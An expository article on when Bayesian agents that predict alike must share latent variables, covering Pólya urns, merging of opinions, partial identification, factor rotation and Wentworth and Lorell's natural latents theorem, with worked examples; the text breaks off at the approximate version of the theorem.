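# Bayesian agents that predict alike with different internal models, and what they must share

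## The question and the terms needed to state it

A Bayesian agent represents its uncertainty as probabilities and learns by conditioning them on what it observes. It usually explains its observations by things it cannot observe, such as the bias of a coin or the temperature of a gas. Two agents can give the same probability to everything either could ever observe and still explain it by quite different hidden things. The question of what they must still have in common belongs to Bayesian statistics and information theory, and it is related to an older question in the philosophy of science.

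### A coin and an urn

Alice and Bob sit in front of a screen and hear a voice behind it call out a series of results, each "heads" or "tails".

Alice thinks the person behind the screen is tossing a coin with a fixed chance p of heads. She regards every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely and takes the tosses to be independent given p. Bob thinks the person has no coin and is drawing balls from a Pólya urn, which starts with one black ball and one white ball. After each draw, the person puts the ball back, adds another of the same colour, and calls "heads" for black or "tails" for white.

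Alice and Bob both assign probability 1/12 to heads, heads, tails. Alice averages p × p × (1 − p) over all values of p. The integral of p² − p³ from 0 to 1 is 1/3 − 1/4, which is 1/12. Bob multiplies the probabilities of the successive draws. The first ball is black with probability 1/2. The urn then holds two black balls and one white, so the second is black with probability 2/3. The urn then holds three black balls and one white, so the third is white with probability 1/4. The product, 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4, is 1/12.

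Alice and Bob assign the same probability to every sequence. Suppose n results contain k heads. Bob's numerators are 1, 2, ..., k for the heads and 1, 2, ..., n − k for the tails, whatever order the results come in, and his denominators are 2, 3, ..., n + 1. The product of his fractions is k!(n − k)!/(n + 1)!, which is also the value of Alice's integral of p^k (1 − p)^(n − k).

The short note *Polya's Urn* uses a quicker way to see this. After k heads in n results, Bob's urn holds k + 1 black balls out of n + 2, so he gives heads on the next result a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2). Alice gets the same fraction from Bayes' rule. This is Laplace's rule of succession, which Pierre-Simon Laplace introduced in the 18th century. As Fortini and Petrone (2024) point out in *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics*, the probability of a whole sequence is the product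 of these one-step predictions. Agents who agree about the next result, whatever has come before, therefore agree about the probability of every sequence.

So Alice and Bob agree on which odds are fair for any bet on the results, whether before the first toss or after the millionth. But they disagree about what is happening behind the screen. Alice believes there is a hidden constant and that no toss affects another, while Bob thinks every draw changes the chances of all the later ones.

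The results are dependent for Alice as well as for Bob. A run of heads makes Alice expect more heads, because she learns something about p from it. Fortini and Petrone insist on this reading of probability. Dependence between observations in an agent's probabilities reflects what the agent can learn about one observation from another, and need not describe any physical influence.

The opposite confusion is also possible. *Undetectable Bayesian Improv Theater* (2024) describes two performers who have promised to toss a biased coin on stage but forgot to bring it. They mime the tosses, and each picks the next result at random with the probability that the results so far would justify. The audience is watching Bob's process and cannot tell it from Alice's.

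Statisticians met the same problem in real data a century ago. Cases of a disease can cluster because some places or people are at higher risk to begin with, or because one case causes others. Greenwood and Yule modelled the first situation in 1920, and Eggenberger and Pólya modelled the second in 1923. Coly, Yao and colleagues (2016) recount in *Distributions to model overdispersed count data* that both pairs arrived at the same distribution of counts, as William Feller stressed in 1943. Coly and colleagues conclude that the dichotomy between "true" and "false" contagion is itself false. This is right about what can be learned from the counts alone, but it seems too strong as a claim about disease, since isolating a patient prevents further cases only if patients infect each other.

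### Terms, with the arithmetic

An **observable** is a quantity that both agents can check directly. X stands for all the observables together, and X1 and X2 stand for two parts of them. In the arithmetic below, X1 is the first result and X2 is the second.

A **latent**, written Λ in general, is a variable in an agent's model that the agent does not observe and uses to explain the observables. Alice's latent is p. Bob's latents are the contents of the urn at each stage. For two results, the latent that matters is the contents after the first draw, which are either two black balls and one white or two white and one black. Bob can work out the contents at each stage from what he has heard, but they are still latent because he never looks into the urn.

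A **generative model** is a joint probability distribution over observables and latents that describes how the observables arise. Bob's model gives the combination "heads, then an urn with two black balls and one white, then heads" a probability of 1/2 × 1 × 2/3 = 1/3. Alice's model gives "p = 0.7, then heads, then heads" a probability density of 1 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49.

The **predictive distribution** is what remains when the agent averages the latents out. In symbols, P(x) is the sum over λ of P(λ) P(x | λ), with an integral in place of the sum if the latent is continuous. For two results:

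| First two results | Alice, averaging over p | Bob, draw by draw |
|---|---|---|
| heads, heads | average of p² = 1/3 | 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3 |
| heads, tails | average of p(1 − p) = 1/6 | 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6 |
| tails, heads | average of (1 − p)p = 1/6 | 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6 |
| tails, tails | average of (1 − p)² = 1/3 | 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3 |

Two agents have **agreement on observables** when their predictive distributions are the same, as the two columns are.

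X1 and X2 are **conditionally independent** given Λ when P(x1, x2 | λ) = P(x1 | λ) × P(x2 | λ) for all values. Alice's results are conditionally independent given p. If p = 0.7, for example, she gives two heads a probability of 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. The results are not independent when she averages over p, because two heads then have probability 1/3 rather than 1/2 × 1/2. The results are also conditionally independent given Bob's latent, the contents of the urn after the first draw. If the urn then holds two black balls and one white, the first result was certainly heads and the second will be heads with probability 2/3, so two heads have probability 1 × 2/3.

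**Entropy**, H(X), measures the uncertainty in a variable X in bits. It is the sum over x of P(x) × log2(1/P(x)). The first result alone has an entropy of 1 bit, like a fair coin. The first two together have an entropy of 2 × (1/3) × log2 3 + 2 × (1/6) × log2 6, or about 1.918 bits. Conditional entropy, H(X2 | X1), is the uncertainty left in X2 for someone who knows X1. Here it is about 1.918 − 1 = 0.918 bits.

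Y is a function of X exactly when the conditional entropy H(Y | X) is 0, meaning that knowing X leaves no uncertainty about Y. For example, the number of heads in two tosses is a function of the two results. The results are not a function of the number of heads, because someone who hears only "one head" does not know which toss it was. That case leaves 1 bit of uncertainty and arises a third of the time, so the conditional entropy of the results given the number of heads is 1/3 of a bit.

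**Mutual information** is the reduction in uncertainty about one variable from learning another, I(X1; X2) = H(X2) − H(X2 | X1). Learning the first result reduces Alice's and Bob's uncertainty about the second by 1 − 0.918 = 0.082 bits, which is all that either agent's latent has to account for in the first two results.

**KL divergence** is the expected number of extra bits an agent needs if it uses a distribution Q when P is correct, given by the sum over x of P(x) × log2(P(x)/Q(x)). Suppose a third listener is certain that the coin is fair and assigns probability 1/4 to each row of the table. If Alice and Bob have the right probabilities, this listener needs (2/3) × log2(4/3) + (1/3) × log2(2/3), or about 0.082, extra bits per pair of results. This equals the mutual information above because the listener's only mistake is to treat the two results as independent. The KL divergence between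 Alice's predictions and Bob's is zero.

### When is one agent's latent a function of the other's?

The question in its current form comes from John Wentworth and David Lorell. In May 2024, Wentworth posted *Why Care About Natural Latents?* on the forum LessWrong. In his example, Alice and Bob look at a string of numbers. Alice models the numbers as independent rolls of one biased die, while Bob models them with a large neural network. Whenever they try to set up a bet, they find their odds are about the same. Alice knows what "the bias of the die" refers to in her own model and wants to know whether anything inside Bob's network corresponds to it. In principle there might be nothing, though Wentworth did not expect that.

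A second post from the same year, *Minimal Motivation of Natural Latents*, gives both agents the same spreadsheet, with an independent sample in each row and a feature in each column. The agents build their models separately and arrive at the same predictive distribution. The question is when one agent can express its latent in terms of the other's. The answer at that stage guaranteed only that an agent could compute its latent from the other's latent plus some independent noise. In the forum version of *Natural Latents*, the two researchers call their earlier write-up "mediocre" and blame the noise for most of its faults.

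The version without noise is in Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, and it runs as follows. Alice and Bob have generative models with latents ΛA and ΛB. They agree on the observables X, and they agree on a way to split X into X1 and X2. (They may disagree about other parts of the world, which the argument leaves out.) Each agent's latent must also account for the whole connection between the parts, meaning that X1 and X2 are independent given ΛA in Alice's model and given ΛB in Bob's. A latent that does this is a mediator. *Under what conditions can Alice be sure that ΛA is a function of ΛB, whichever mediator Bob happens to use?*

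Alice has to be *sure* without looking inside Bob's model. She knows only her own model and that Bob predicts as she does, so she needs a condition that holds for every such Bob. The requirement that both latents be mediators is just as important. Without it, Bob could use a table listing the probability of every sequence, with no latents, and Alice's latent would have nothing to be a function of.

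If ΛA is a function of ΛB, anyone who knows the value of Bob's latent can compute the value of Alice's. The reverse may not hold, because Bob's latent may contain much more information. When each is a function of the other, the two latents are isomorphic and differ only in how the agents label the values.

For the coin and the urn, with one result in each part, Alice's latent p is not a function of Bob's. An urn with two black balls and one white makes high values of p more likely but rules out only p = 0. Bob's latent is not a function of p either, because someone who knew p exactly would still have, on average, 0.721 bits of the original 1 bit of uncertainty about the first draw, and hence about the urn. Yet both latents explain the same 0.082 bits of mutual information between X1 and X2.

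The two models become more alike as the parts get longer. If X1 is the first thousand results, the proportion of black balls in Bob's urn afterwards gives p to within about 0.03. If the draws never end, the proportion settles on a limit, and *Polya’s Urn* proves that Bob's probabilities for that limit are uniform between 0 and 1, the same as Alice's probabilities for p. Bob does not believe in a hidden constant, but his model implies a quantity that behaves just like hers. De Finetti's theorem extends this result to any endless series whose order carries no information.

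Wentworth and Lorell want to know when people from different cultures, or people and AI systems, can reliably translate each other's concepts, and when a scientific concept will survive into a future theory. They trace the problem to W. V. O. Quine. In *Quine's Underdetermination Thesis*, Johannesson (2022) summarises Quine's 1975 thesis as the claim that every scientific theory has a rival that contradicts it, fits the same possible evidence, and is not just a rewording of it. Quine left open whether the thesis is true.

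### Content, amount and structure

"Sharing a latent" can mean several things, and a result about one of them may be silent on the others.

Wentworth and Lorell ask about the *content* of a latent, meaning what an agent learns from its value. If Alice's colleague uses the chance of tails, 1 − p, or the odds, p/(1 − p), instead of p, the colleague's latent has the same content as Alice's under a different label, and a fixed formula converts one into the other.

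Sharing only the *amount* of information is a much weaker condition. Imagine a listener, Dora, who thinks the person behind the screen wrote down the second result in advance by tossing a fair coin, then chose the first result to match it with probability 2/3. This theory yields exactly the table above, and the note is a mediator. Dora's note and Bob's urn after the first draw each have an entropy of 1 bit, but the urn records the first result and the note records the second, so each gives only 0.082 bits of information about the other. A theorem that fixed only the number of bits in a latent would not distinguish Bob's latent from Dora's.

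Models can differ in *structure* when an agent has several latents. Suppose two coins have separate unknown biases, p and q. One agent's latents are p and q, and another's are the average of the two biases and the difference between them. Either agent can compute the other's pair from its own, so the two pairs have the same content. But p affects only the first coin, while the average affects both. Alice's and Bob's models of a long series of results also differ in structure. In Alice's, every toss depends directly on a single latent, while Bob's has a chain of urns, each made by adding a ball to the one before.

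## Why data can settle the predictions and leave the latents open

Alice and Bob agreed about every sequence of heads and tails before they had heard any. Most agents start from different priors and disagree about what they will see, then come to predict alike as they watch the same data.

### How forecasts come together

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that forecasts must converge under a single condition. Let P be Alice's probability distribution over infinite sequences of observations, and let Q be Bob's. Q is **absolutely continuous** with respect to P if every event with probability 0 under P also has probability 0 under Q. Bob can then be certain that his forecasts and Alice's will converge. If P is also absolutely continuous with respect to Q, Alice can be equally certain. In *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"* (1996),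 Miller and Sanchirico describe the two-way condition as agreement on what events are possible, so the agents may still give a possible event very different probabilities.

The theorem measures the gap between two forecasts by their **total variation distance**, which is the largest difference between the probabilities the agents give to any future event. These events can concern the entire future, such as heads making up more than 60% of all remaining tosses. The distance is 0 if the agents agree on every probability, and 1 if one agent is certain of something the other thinks impossible. Under the condition, the distance shrinks to 0 with probability 1.

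The proof in QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, a lecture from an open economics course, tracks the probability Bob gave to the data so far divided by the probability Alice gave to them. Under Alice's probabilities this ratio is a martingale, so its expected value after the next observation equals its present value. The ratio converges to a limit, and absolute continuity makes Bob certain that the limit is positive. If the two forecasts were still far apart at a late stage, some future observations would be much more probable for one agent than for the other, and seeing them would move the ratio. But the ratio has nearly stopped moving by then, so the forecasts must be close.

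Miller and Sanchirico reach the same conclusion through betting. If the forecasts stayed apart forever, the agents could keep finding bets that both expected to win. Both would then be sure of coming out ahead in the long run, which contradicts the assumption that they agree about what is possible. *Convergence of opinions* (2023) proves a game-theoretic version of the theorem, in which a gambler can discredit at least one of two forecasters by betting against his forecasts, unless the two sets of forecasts converge in total variation.

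Two agents violate the condition if one is certain that a coin's chance of heads is 0.4 and the other is certain that it is 0.6. Neither ever learns anything, and the distance between them is 1 at every stage.

QuantEcon simulates a less stubborn pair, a sceptic who initially gives heads a probability of 0.11 and an optimist who gives it 0.89. After 600 tosses of a coin with a 0.65 chance of heads, their probabilities for the next toss are about 0.635 and 0.647. The total variation distance falls much more slowly, from 0.99 to 0.23, because the agents can still disagree about the exact long-run proportion of heads. The lecture's approximation for this distance is 5.85 divided by the square root of the number of tosses, so reaching 0.01 would take about 340,000 tosses.

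The theorem does not strictly cover this simulation, because both agents give probability 0 to the coin's true long-run proportion, exactly 0.65. Their forecasts merge anyway, since each agent's posterior approaches the same narrow normal distribution. Forecasts of the near future also need less than absolute continuity. *Compatible Measures and Merging* proves that they almost always become accurate if, for example, the agent's probabilities are spread around the true process.

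### What stays open

P and Q are both predictive distributions, so the theorem places no constraint on what the agents believe about their latents.

Suppose Alice and Bob take many readings from one thermometer in a room. Each reading is normally distributed with mean a + b and variance 1, where a is how much warmer the room is than usual and b is the thermometer's constant error. Both agents start out expecting a and b to be 0 and treating them as independent. Alice's priors for a and b both have variance 1. Bob trusts the manufacturer more, and his priors have variance 1.5 for a and 0.5 for b.

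The sum a + b has variance 2 for both agents, so both expect a first reading of 0, with variance 3. After n readings with an average of m, both expect the next one to be 2nm/(2n + 1), with variance 1 + 2/(2n + 1), so they always make the same predictions about the thermometer's readings.

Suppose there have been enough readings to fix a + b at 4. Each agent divides the 4 between a and b in proportion to its prior variances. Alice attributes half of it to the room and expects a to be 2, while Bob attributes three quarters of it to the room and expects a to be 3. Their standard deviations for a are 0.71 and 0.61, so Alice gives a 24% probability that a is above 2.5 and Bob gives 79%. They will always disagree about this, because further readings give no information about how to divide the total. Both expected a to be 0 before the readings, so their expectations diverged because of the data.

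A second thermometer would help, since its error would be separate. If both agents expect that error to be 0, Alice expects the new thermometer to show 2 and Bob expects 3. So they agree only about the first thermometer, and if the observables include readings from both, they never agreed on the observables.

Gustafson (2011), in *Bayesian Inference in Partially Identified Models*, gives the general rule. Let θ stand for all the unknown quantities in a model, and let φ be the part of θ that affects the distribution of the data. Then

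P(θ | data) = P(φ | data) × P(θ | φ).

The first factor concentrates on the true value of φ as data accumulate. The data do not appear in the second factor, because all values of θ with the same φ make the data equally probable, so Bayes' rule multiplies their probabilities by the same amount. An agent's belief about θ therefore approaches its prior conditional on the true φ. For Alice and Bob, φ is a + b. Statisticians call φ identified and whatever it leaves open unidentified.

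Under this rule, an agent can still learn about an unidentified quantity. Alice's variance for a fell from 1 to 0.5 because her prior connects a with the sum. The data never change the distribution of the unidentified quantity *given* the identified one, as Florens and Simoni (2021) explain in *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis*. They also recall Dennis Lindley's 1971 remark that a lack of identification causes a Bayesian no real difficulty. This is true for a single agent, who always has a posterior to act on, but it is less comforting for two agents who hope to agree.

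Data sometimes set limits on an unidentified quantity. Gustafson considers a medical trial in which some patients never take the treatment, some always take it, and the rest follow their assignment. Such a trial can't show how the first group would fare with the treatment or the second without it. If 60% of patients comply, an infinitely large trial might show only that the treatment raises the average chance of a good outcome by between 0.3 and 0.7. A Bayesian ends up with a distribution over this interval. With Gustafson's prior, this distribution has a flat top from 0.35 to 0.65 if 5% of patients always take the treatment, and from 0.45 to 0.55 if 15% do.

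Gustafson finds that the shape of this distribution improves an agent's estimates on average, but the averaging uses the same prior that produced the shape. A second agent with a different prior that also allows every outcome rate would have the same interval but a distribution of a different shape, so the two agents are sure to share only the interval.

Raffaella Giacomini and Toru Kitagawa proposed in 2021 that analysts should consider every form that the unrevisable part of the prior could take. As *Partially Identified Ambiguity* (2026) describes the method, the analyst keeps one prior for φ and combines it with every possible conditional distribution of θ given φ. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) adopts the method so that the choice of policy does not depend on a prior that data cannot correct. However, the method is only as informative as the limits, and in the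 thermometer example *a* could still take any value.

### When a small doubt prevents agreement

The thermometer readings contain no information about how to divide their total. For informative signals, L. J. Savage gave the classic result in 1954 that a Bayesian will eventually learn the truth unless they give it probability 0 at the start. Economists rely on this idea when they assume that people with a long shared experience have the same beliefs. *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2016) shows that a very small change in the assumptions can make this result fail.

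In the simplest model of Acemoglu and colleagues, the world is in an unobserved state, A or B, and two agents watch the same endless series of signals, each of which is a or b. Given the state, the signals are independent and have a fixed frequency. Textbook models assume that the agents know the frequencies, for example that 70% of signals are a in state A and 30% in state B, so they can identify the state by counting signals. Acemoglu and colleagues instead let each agent be slightly unsure of the frequencies, so that no frequency is impossible in either state. The agents still learn the frequency ρ of a from the signals. But each agent's final odds on A against B are its prior odds multiplied by f_A(ρ)/f_B(ρ), where f_A and f_B are the agent's prior densities for the frequency in states A and B.

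Suppose Alice starts with a probability of 1/3 for state A. She is 99% confident that between 69% and 71% of the signals will match the state, and spreads the other 1% evenly over all frequencies. Bob starts with 2/3 for state A, and his favoured range is 74% to 76%. In the data, 70% of the signals are a. Alice's density for this frequency is 0.01 + 0.99/0.02 = 49.51 in state A and only 0.01 in state B, so she becomes almost certain of A. For Bob, 70% lies outside the favoured range in both states. His density for it is 0.01 in each, so he treats the signals as uninformative and keeps his probability of 2/3 for ever. Yet both agents give the next signal a 70% chance of being a.

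From the start, Alice was about 99% sure that she would learn the state and Bob would not, and Bob was equally sure that he would learn it and Alice would not.

Acemoglu and colleagues prove that every model with known frequencies is fragile in this way. However small the doubt, some form of it leaves the agents' final beliefs about the state more than a fixed amount apart on almost every sequence. In their leading family of cases, agreement breaks down if the agents' densities have heavy tails, like the Pareto distribution, but survives if the tails are thin, like the normal distribution's. Beliefs may also stay close for a long time and separate only when the agents know the frequency precisely enough for fine differences between their densities to matter.

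Acemoglu and colleagues use an example to explain why an agent might treat more a signals as weaker evidence for A. A university president has heard that a certain journal publishes only exceptional work. Three papers in it impress her, and five impress her more, but two thousand would make her doubt what she had heard about the journal. The researchers also prove that the fragility can remain even when more a signals always favour A. Their result undermines the argument that shared experience must produce shared beliefs, but it does not show how often real disagreements arise this way.

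The result is consistent with Blackwell and Dubins. Acemoglu and colleagues keep absolute continuity, because neither agent rules out a frequency that the other allows, and so the forecasts merge. But they drop *full identification*, the assumption that no frequency is possible in both states.

### Ways in which the latents can differ

Agents that predict alike can have different latents for several reasons, and how likely one agent is to work out another's latent depends on which reason applies.

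| Difference | First agent's latent | Second agent's latent | Does the second give the first? | Does the first give the second? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renamed values | temperature in Celsius | temperature in Fahrenheit | yes | yes |
| Inert noise | temperature | temperature and an unrelated die roll | yes | no |
| Unneeded detail | whether a patient has flu | which of several strains, all with the same symptoms | yes | no |
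| No explicit latent | temperature and thermometer error | none, only a formula for the next reading | no | nothing to work out |
| Rotation | verbal and numerical ability | general ability and a leaning towards numbers | as a pair | as a pair |

Renaming doesn't change content, but it can distort comparisons. Probabilities of heads of 0.5 and 0.6 are as far apart as 0.8 and 0.9. In odds, the first pair is 1 and 1.5 and the second is 4 and 9, so an agent that uses odds will find the second gap ten times as large as the first.

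A latent can include so much unneeded detail that it copies the data. *Minimal Motivation of Natural Latents* points out that any set of variables is independent given all but one of them, so a copy of all but one of the observables always qualifies as a latent. Bob's urn after the first draw was in effect such a copy.

A model can imply a latent it does not contain, as Bob's urn implied a long-run proportion of heads. The forecasting formula 2nm/(2n + 1) likewise implies that the average of the readings converges to a limit, which has the same distribution as a + b in Alice's model. But nothing in the formula corresponds to a alone.

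Rotation is the subtlest case. Alice explains scores on a vocabulary test and an arithmetic test by two independent normal factors, which she calls verbal and numerical ability. The scores and the factors all have mean 0 and variance 1. A factor's weight in a score is its *loading*. The vocabulary test has loadings of 0.8 on verbal ability and 0.2 on numerical ability, and the arithmetic test has loadings of 0.2 and 0.8. Each score also includes separate noise with variance 0.32. The covariance of the two scores is then 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32.

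Bob rotates Alice's axes by 45 degrees. His first factor, which he calls general ability, is the sum of verbal and numerical ability divided by √2. His second is numerical minus verbal ability, also divided by √2. The loadings become (0.71, −0.42) for vocabulary and (0.71, 0.42) for arithmetic. The covariance is still 0.50 − 0.18 = 0.32, and each score still has variance 0.50 + 0.18 + 0.32 = 1. Normal distributions with the same means and covariances are identical, so the agents agree on observables. Bob's factors are also independent of each other, like Alice's, because rotation doesn't change the joint distribution of independent normal factors with mean zero and equal variance.

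Anyone who has both of Alice's factors can calculate both of Bob's, and vice versa. The agents share the plane that the factors span, but no single factor. Verbal ability correlates at 0.71 with general ability and leaves half of its variance unexplained, so we cannot tell from the scores whether there "really" is a general ability.

Statisticians usually settle this by convention. *Identifiability of latent variable models with flexible latent distributions* (2026) first fixes the scale of the latents and then mentions rotation methods such as varimax, which Henry Kaiser introduced in 1958. Varimax favours loadings that are either large or close to zero, and here it selects Alice's. If Bob also uses varimax, they will have the same factors, but only because they follow the same rule.

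Rotation arises in macroeconomics when economists try to explain forecast errors by underlying shocks, such as a change in interest-rate policy. Under the usual restrictions, the data never update the prior for the rotation once the identified quantities are known, according to *Identification and Inference Under Narrative Restrictions* (2021). Some economists add information about the shocks in particular historical episodes, which rules out some rotations but leaves the relative prior weights of the rest unchanged.

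Agents with identical equations and the same rotation can still have different latents, as Peeters (2026) explains in *Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and its Implications for Data Representation*. Test scores yield only an estimate of a factor. Adding noise to this estimate produces a variable that satisfies the model, provided the noise is the right size and unrelated to the scores. Alice's factor could be the estimate plus some noise term, and Bob's could be the estimate minus the same term. If the scores predict a share r of the factor's variance, the correlation between the two versions is 2r − 1. At r = 1/2 the versions are uncorrelated, although each fits every equation.

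More tests reduce the problem. Suppose each test has a loading of 0.71 on one common factor and separate noise with variance 0.5. With k tests, r is k/(k + 1), and the lowest possible correlation between two versions of the factor is (k − 1)/(k + 1). That minimum is 0.5 for three tests, 0.9 for 19 and 0.98 for 99.

Peeters traces the problem to Edwin Wilson's review of Charles Spearman's 1927 book on general intelligence. He disagrees with David Bartholomew, who argued in the 1980s that the problem is only ordinary uncertainty about a factor's value, which a posterior distribution fully expresses. Bartholomew is right that two agents with the same equations and scores have the same posterior. But Alice's factor still need not be a function of Bob's, and with few tests it may be far from one.

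### Which changes leave the predictions alone

Xi and Bloem-Reddy (2022), in *Indeterminacy in Generative Models*, give an exact answer for a large class of models. Each model has a latent z with some distribution and a function f, called the generator. The observation x is f(z) after noise of a fixed kind is applied. In the simplest case, x = f(z) + noise. The modeller decides in advance which generators and latent distributions to allow.

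Alice's generator, f_A, turns a value of her latent into a noiseless observation. Running Bob's generator, f_B, backwards on that observation gives the value of his latent that would have produced it. Together, these two steps define a translation T from Alice's latent to Bob's. Xi and Bloem-Reddy prove that the agents have the same predictive distribution exactly when T turns the distribution of Alice's latent into the distribution of Bob's. They also prove that T is the only translation between the two models, apart from exceptions with total probability 0.

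A change of latents leaves the predictions unchanged only if it meets two requirements. It must be the result of running one allowed generator forwards and then another backwards, and it must turn one allowed latent distribution into another. Predictions cannot rule out any change that meets both.

Alice and Bob allow only linear generators and only the round normal distribution for the factors. A 45-degree turn is linear and leaves a round cloud round, so it passes both tests. Doubling verbal ability is linear but stretches the cloud, so it fails. A swirl that turns each point around the centre by an angle that depends on its distance from the centre keeps the cloud round but is not linear, so it fails too. If the agents allowed any smooth generator, as modellers do when they use a flexible neural network, the swirl would also be possible. Allowing fewer generators or distributions leaves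 fewer possible differences, and extra assumptions can sometimes eliminate them.

The result depends on the strong assumption that different values of the latent give different noiseless observations and that all allowed generators produce the same range of observations. This excludes inert noise and unneeded detail from the outset, as well as the thermometer, since a = 2, b = 2 and a = 3, b = 1 both give 4. The assumption about noise rules out most models of discrete data, including the coin. So the theorem fully describes renaming and rotation, even in very complicated forms, but does not apply to the other differences in the table. Xi and Bloem-Reddy acknowledge that models without the strong assumption would need a substantially different theory.

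When a model's latents are not unique, a calculation is safe if its result stays the same under every change to the model that preserves the predictions. Suppose one laboratory has fitted Alice's model and another has fitted Bob's, and each raises "factor 1" by one unit. In Alice's model, the vocabulary score rises by 0.8 and the arithmetic score by 0.2. In Bob's, both rise by 0.71. The laboratories would have agreed if each had measured the distance between the same two people in its factor plane, because rotating the plane does not change distances.

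With a flexible generator, the data generally don't determine straight-line distances between latent values. In *Identifying Metric Structures of Deep Latent Variable Models*, Syrota, Zainchkovskyy and colleagues (2025) trained the same kind of neural network repeatedly on data about gene activity in cells. The runs produced similar clusters of cells but placed them at different distances from one another. Syrota and colleagues instead measure distance by drawing a path between two latent values, passing every point on it through the generator, and measuring the length of the resulting curve among the observations. The distance is the length of the shortest such curve. If two smooth generators trace out the same surface and neither folds or crosses itself, this distance is the same for both. The same holds for angles and volumes. Straight-line distances between latents are fixed only if the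 surface is flat.

Syrota and colleagues trained 30 networks from different random starts and measured the distances between the same 100 pairs of images in each. The new distance varied less across networks than the straight-line distance did. This held for images of handwritten digits, where the generator met all the assumptions, and for photographs of faces, where different latents were not guaranteed to give different observations.

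The method requires choosing how to measure distances between observations, and two agents who choose differently will get different results. Syrota and colleagues consider this requirement reasonable, since most data come with units of measurement. The shared distance is measured along the surface of possible observations, on which the two agents already agreed, and the latents only label points on that surface.

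## When one agent's latent is guaranteed to be a function of the other's

Xi and Bloem-Reddy limit how much two agents' latents can differ by restricting the models both agents can use. Wentworth and Lorell instead restrict Alice's latent and let Bob use almost any model. Their theorem identifies exactly which latents Alice can be sure of recovering from Bob's.

### The theorem

This section uses the same assumptions as before. Alice and Bob agree on the observables and on how to split them into X1 and X2, and each agent's latent is a mediator.

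In symbols, Λ is a **mediator** if X1 and X2 are conditionally independent given Λ, which means that

I(X1; X2 | Λ) = 0.

Here I(X1; X2 | Λ) is the conditional mutual information, the number of bits that X1 gives about X2 to someone who already knows Λ.

Λ is a **redund** if there are functions f1 and f2 such that

Λ = f1(X1) = f2(X2) with probability 1, or equivalently H(Λ | X1) = H(Λ | X2) = 0.

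Either part of the observables alone is enough to work out the value of a redund. In Wentworth and Lorell's example, the observables are small patches of a picture of a bike, and the bike's colour is a redund because any one patch reveals it.

A **natural latent** is both a mediator and a redund. By the theorem, Alice can be sure her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever mediator he uses, if and only if her latent is natural.

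### Why a mediator determines a redund

Let R be any redund and M any mediator. Given M = m, X1 and X2 are independent, so f1(X1) and f2(X2) are independent too. But f1(X1) and f2(X2) both equal R, so R is independent of itself given M = m.

Only a constant can be independent of itself. Let q be the probability that R = r given m. The probability that f1(X1) and f2(X2) both equal r is q, because they are always equal. It is also q × q, because they are independent given m. So q = q², and q is either 0 or 1. Given M, R therefore has a single value with probability 1, so R is a function of M.

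Wentworth and Lorell think of the mediator as the only route by which information can pass between X1 and X2, so anything that can be determined from X1 alone and also from X2 alone must have passed through it.

The proof uses agreement on observables in one step. Alice knows that f1(X1) = f2(X2) always holds in her model. This equation involves only observables, so it also holds in Bob's model, even if Bob has never thought of R.

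A natural latent is both a mediator and a redund. Because it is a redund, every mediator determines it, so it is the *smallest mediator*, and any other mediator contains all its information and perhaps more. Because it is a mediator, it determines every redund, so it is also the *largest redund*. If Alice and Bob both use natural latents, each latent determines the other and they are isomorphic. If only Alice's is natural, she can translate from Bob's latent to hers but perhaps not back.

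### A case with exact numbers

Suppose X1 and X2 each take a value from 1 to 4, with these probabilities:

| | X2 = 1 | X2 = 2 | X2 = 3 | X2 = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **X1 = 1** | 1/8 | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |
| **X1 = 2** | 1/8 | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |
| **X1 = 3** | 0 | 0 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| **X1 = 4** | 0 | 0 | 1/8 | 1/8 |

Alice's latent is the block, which is "low" if the numbers are 1 or 2 and "high" if they are 3 or 4. Each block has probability 1/2, so her latent has an entropy of 1 bit.

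The block label is a redund, because either number alone determines it. It is also a mediator, because X1 and X2 are independent within each block: each of the four pairs has probability 1/4, which is 1/2 × 1/2. So the block label is a natural latent, and it accounts for the full 1 bit of mutual information between X1 and X2.

Now suppose that Bob's latent is a copy of X1, with an entropy of 2 bits. It is a mediator, since someone who already knows X1 can learn nothing more about it from X2. Alice can get her latent from Bob's by checking whether it is greater than 2. Bob's other bit, which indicates whether X1 is the smaller or larger number in its block, doesn't help predict X2 and isn't in Alice's latent, so Bob's latent is not a function of hers.

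Apart from constants, the block label is also the only redund here, up to renaming. The pairs (1, 1), (1, 2), (2, 1) and (2, 2) are all possible, so f1(1), f2(1), f1(2) and f2(2) must all be equal. The same argument applies to the high block, so a redund can depend only on the block label.

### Why no weaker condition is enough

The converse also uses Bob's copy of X1. A copy of X1 is a mediator for every distribution, and so is a copy of X2. Bob could use either, and Alice cannot rule them out without looking inside his model. If her latent must be a function of *every* latent Bob could use, it must be a function of X1 alone and also a function of X2 alone. This makes it a redund, and because it is a mediator by assumption, it is natural.

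That assumption about Alice's latent is needed. A constant is a function of every latent Bob could have, but it explains nothing.

The example with two results already contains copies of this kind. Bob's urn after the first draw records the first result, and Dora's note records the second. If Alice's latent were guaranteed to be a function of Bob's and also of Dora's, it would have to be a function of each result alone. All four combinations of heads and tails are possible, so it would have to be constant, and a constant cannot account for the 0.082 bits of mutual information between the results. There is therefore no natural latent, and no latent Alice might choose is guaranteed to be a function of the other agent's.

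The same problem arises whenever every value of X1 can occur with every value of X2. Wentworth and Lorell remarked in an earlier post that a natural latent can then exist only if X1 and X2 are independent, and then there is nothing to explain. In general, an exact natural latent exists only if some equation f1(X1) = f2(X2) always holds and X1 and X2 are independent given the value of f1(X1). The zeros in the table make this possible. Where no natural latent exists, the agents may still share the common part, which is the largest redund.

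### Allowing for small errors

Few real quantities satisfy these conditions exactly. Wentworth and Lorell therefore prove a version with errors, which is equivalent to

H(R | M) ≤ I(X1; X2 | M) + H(R | X1) + H(R | X2).

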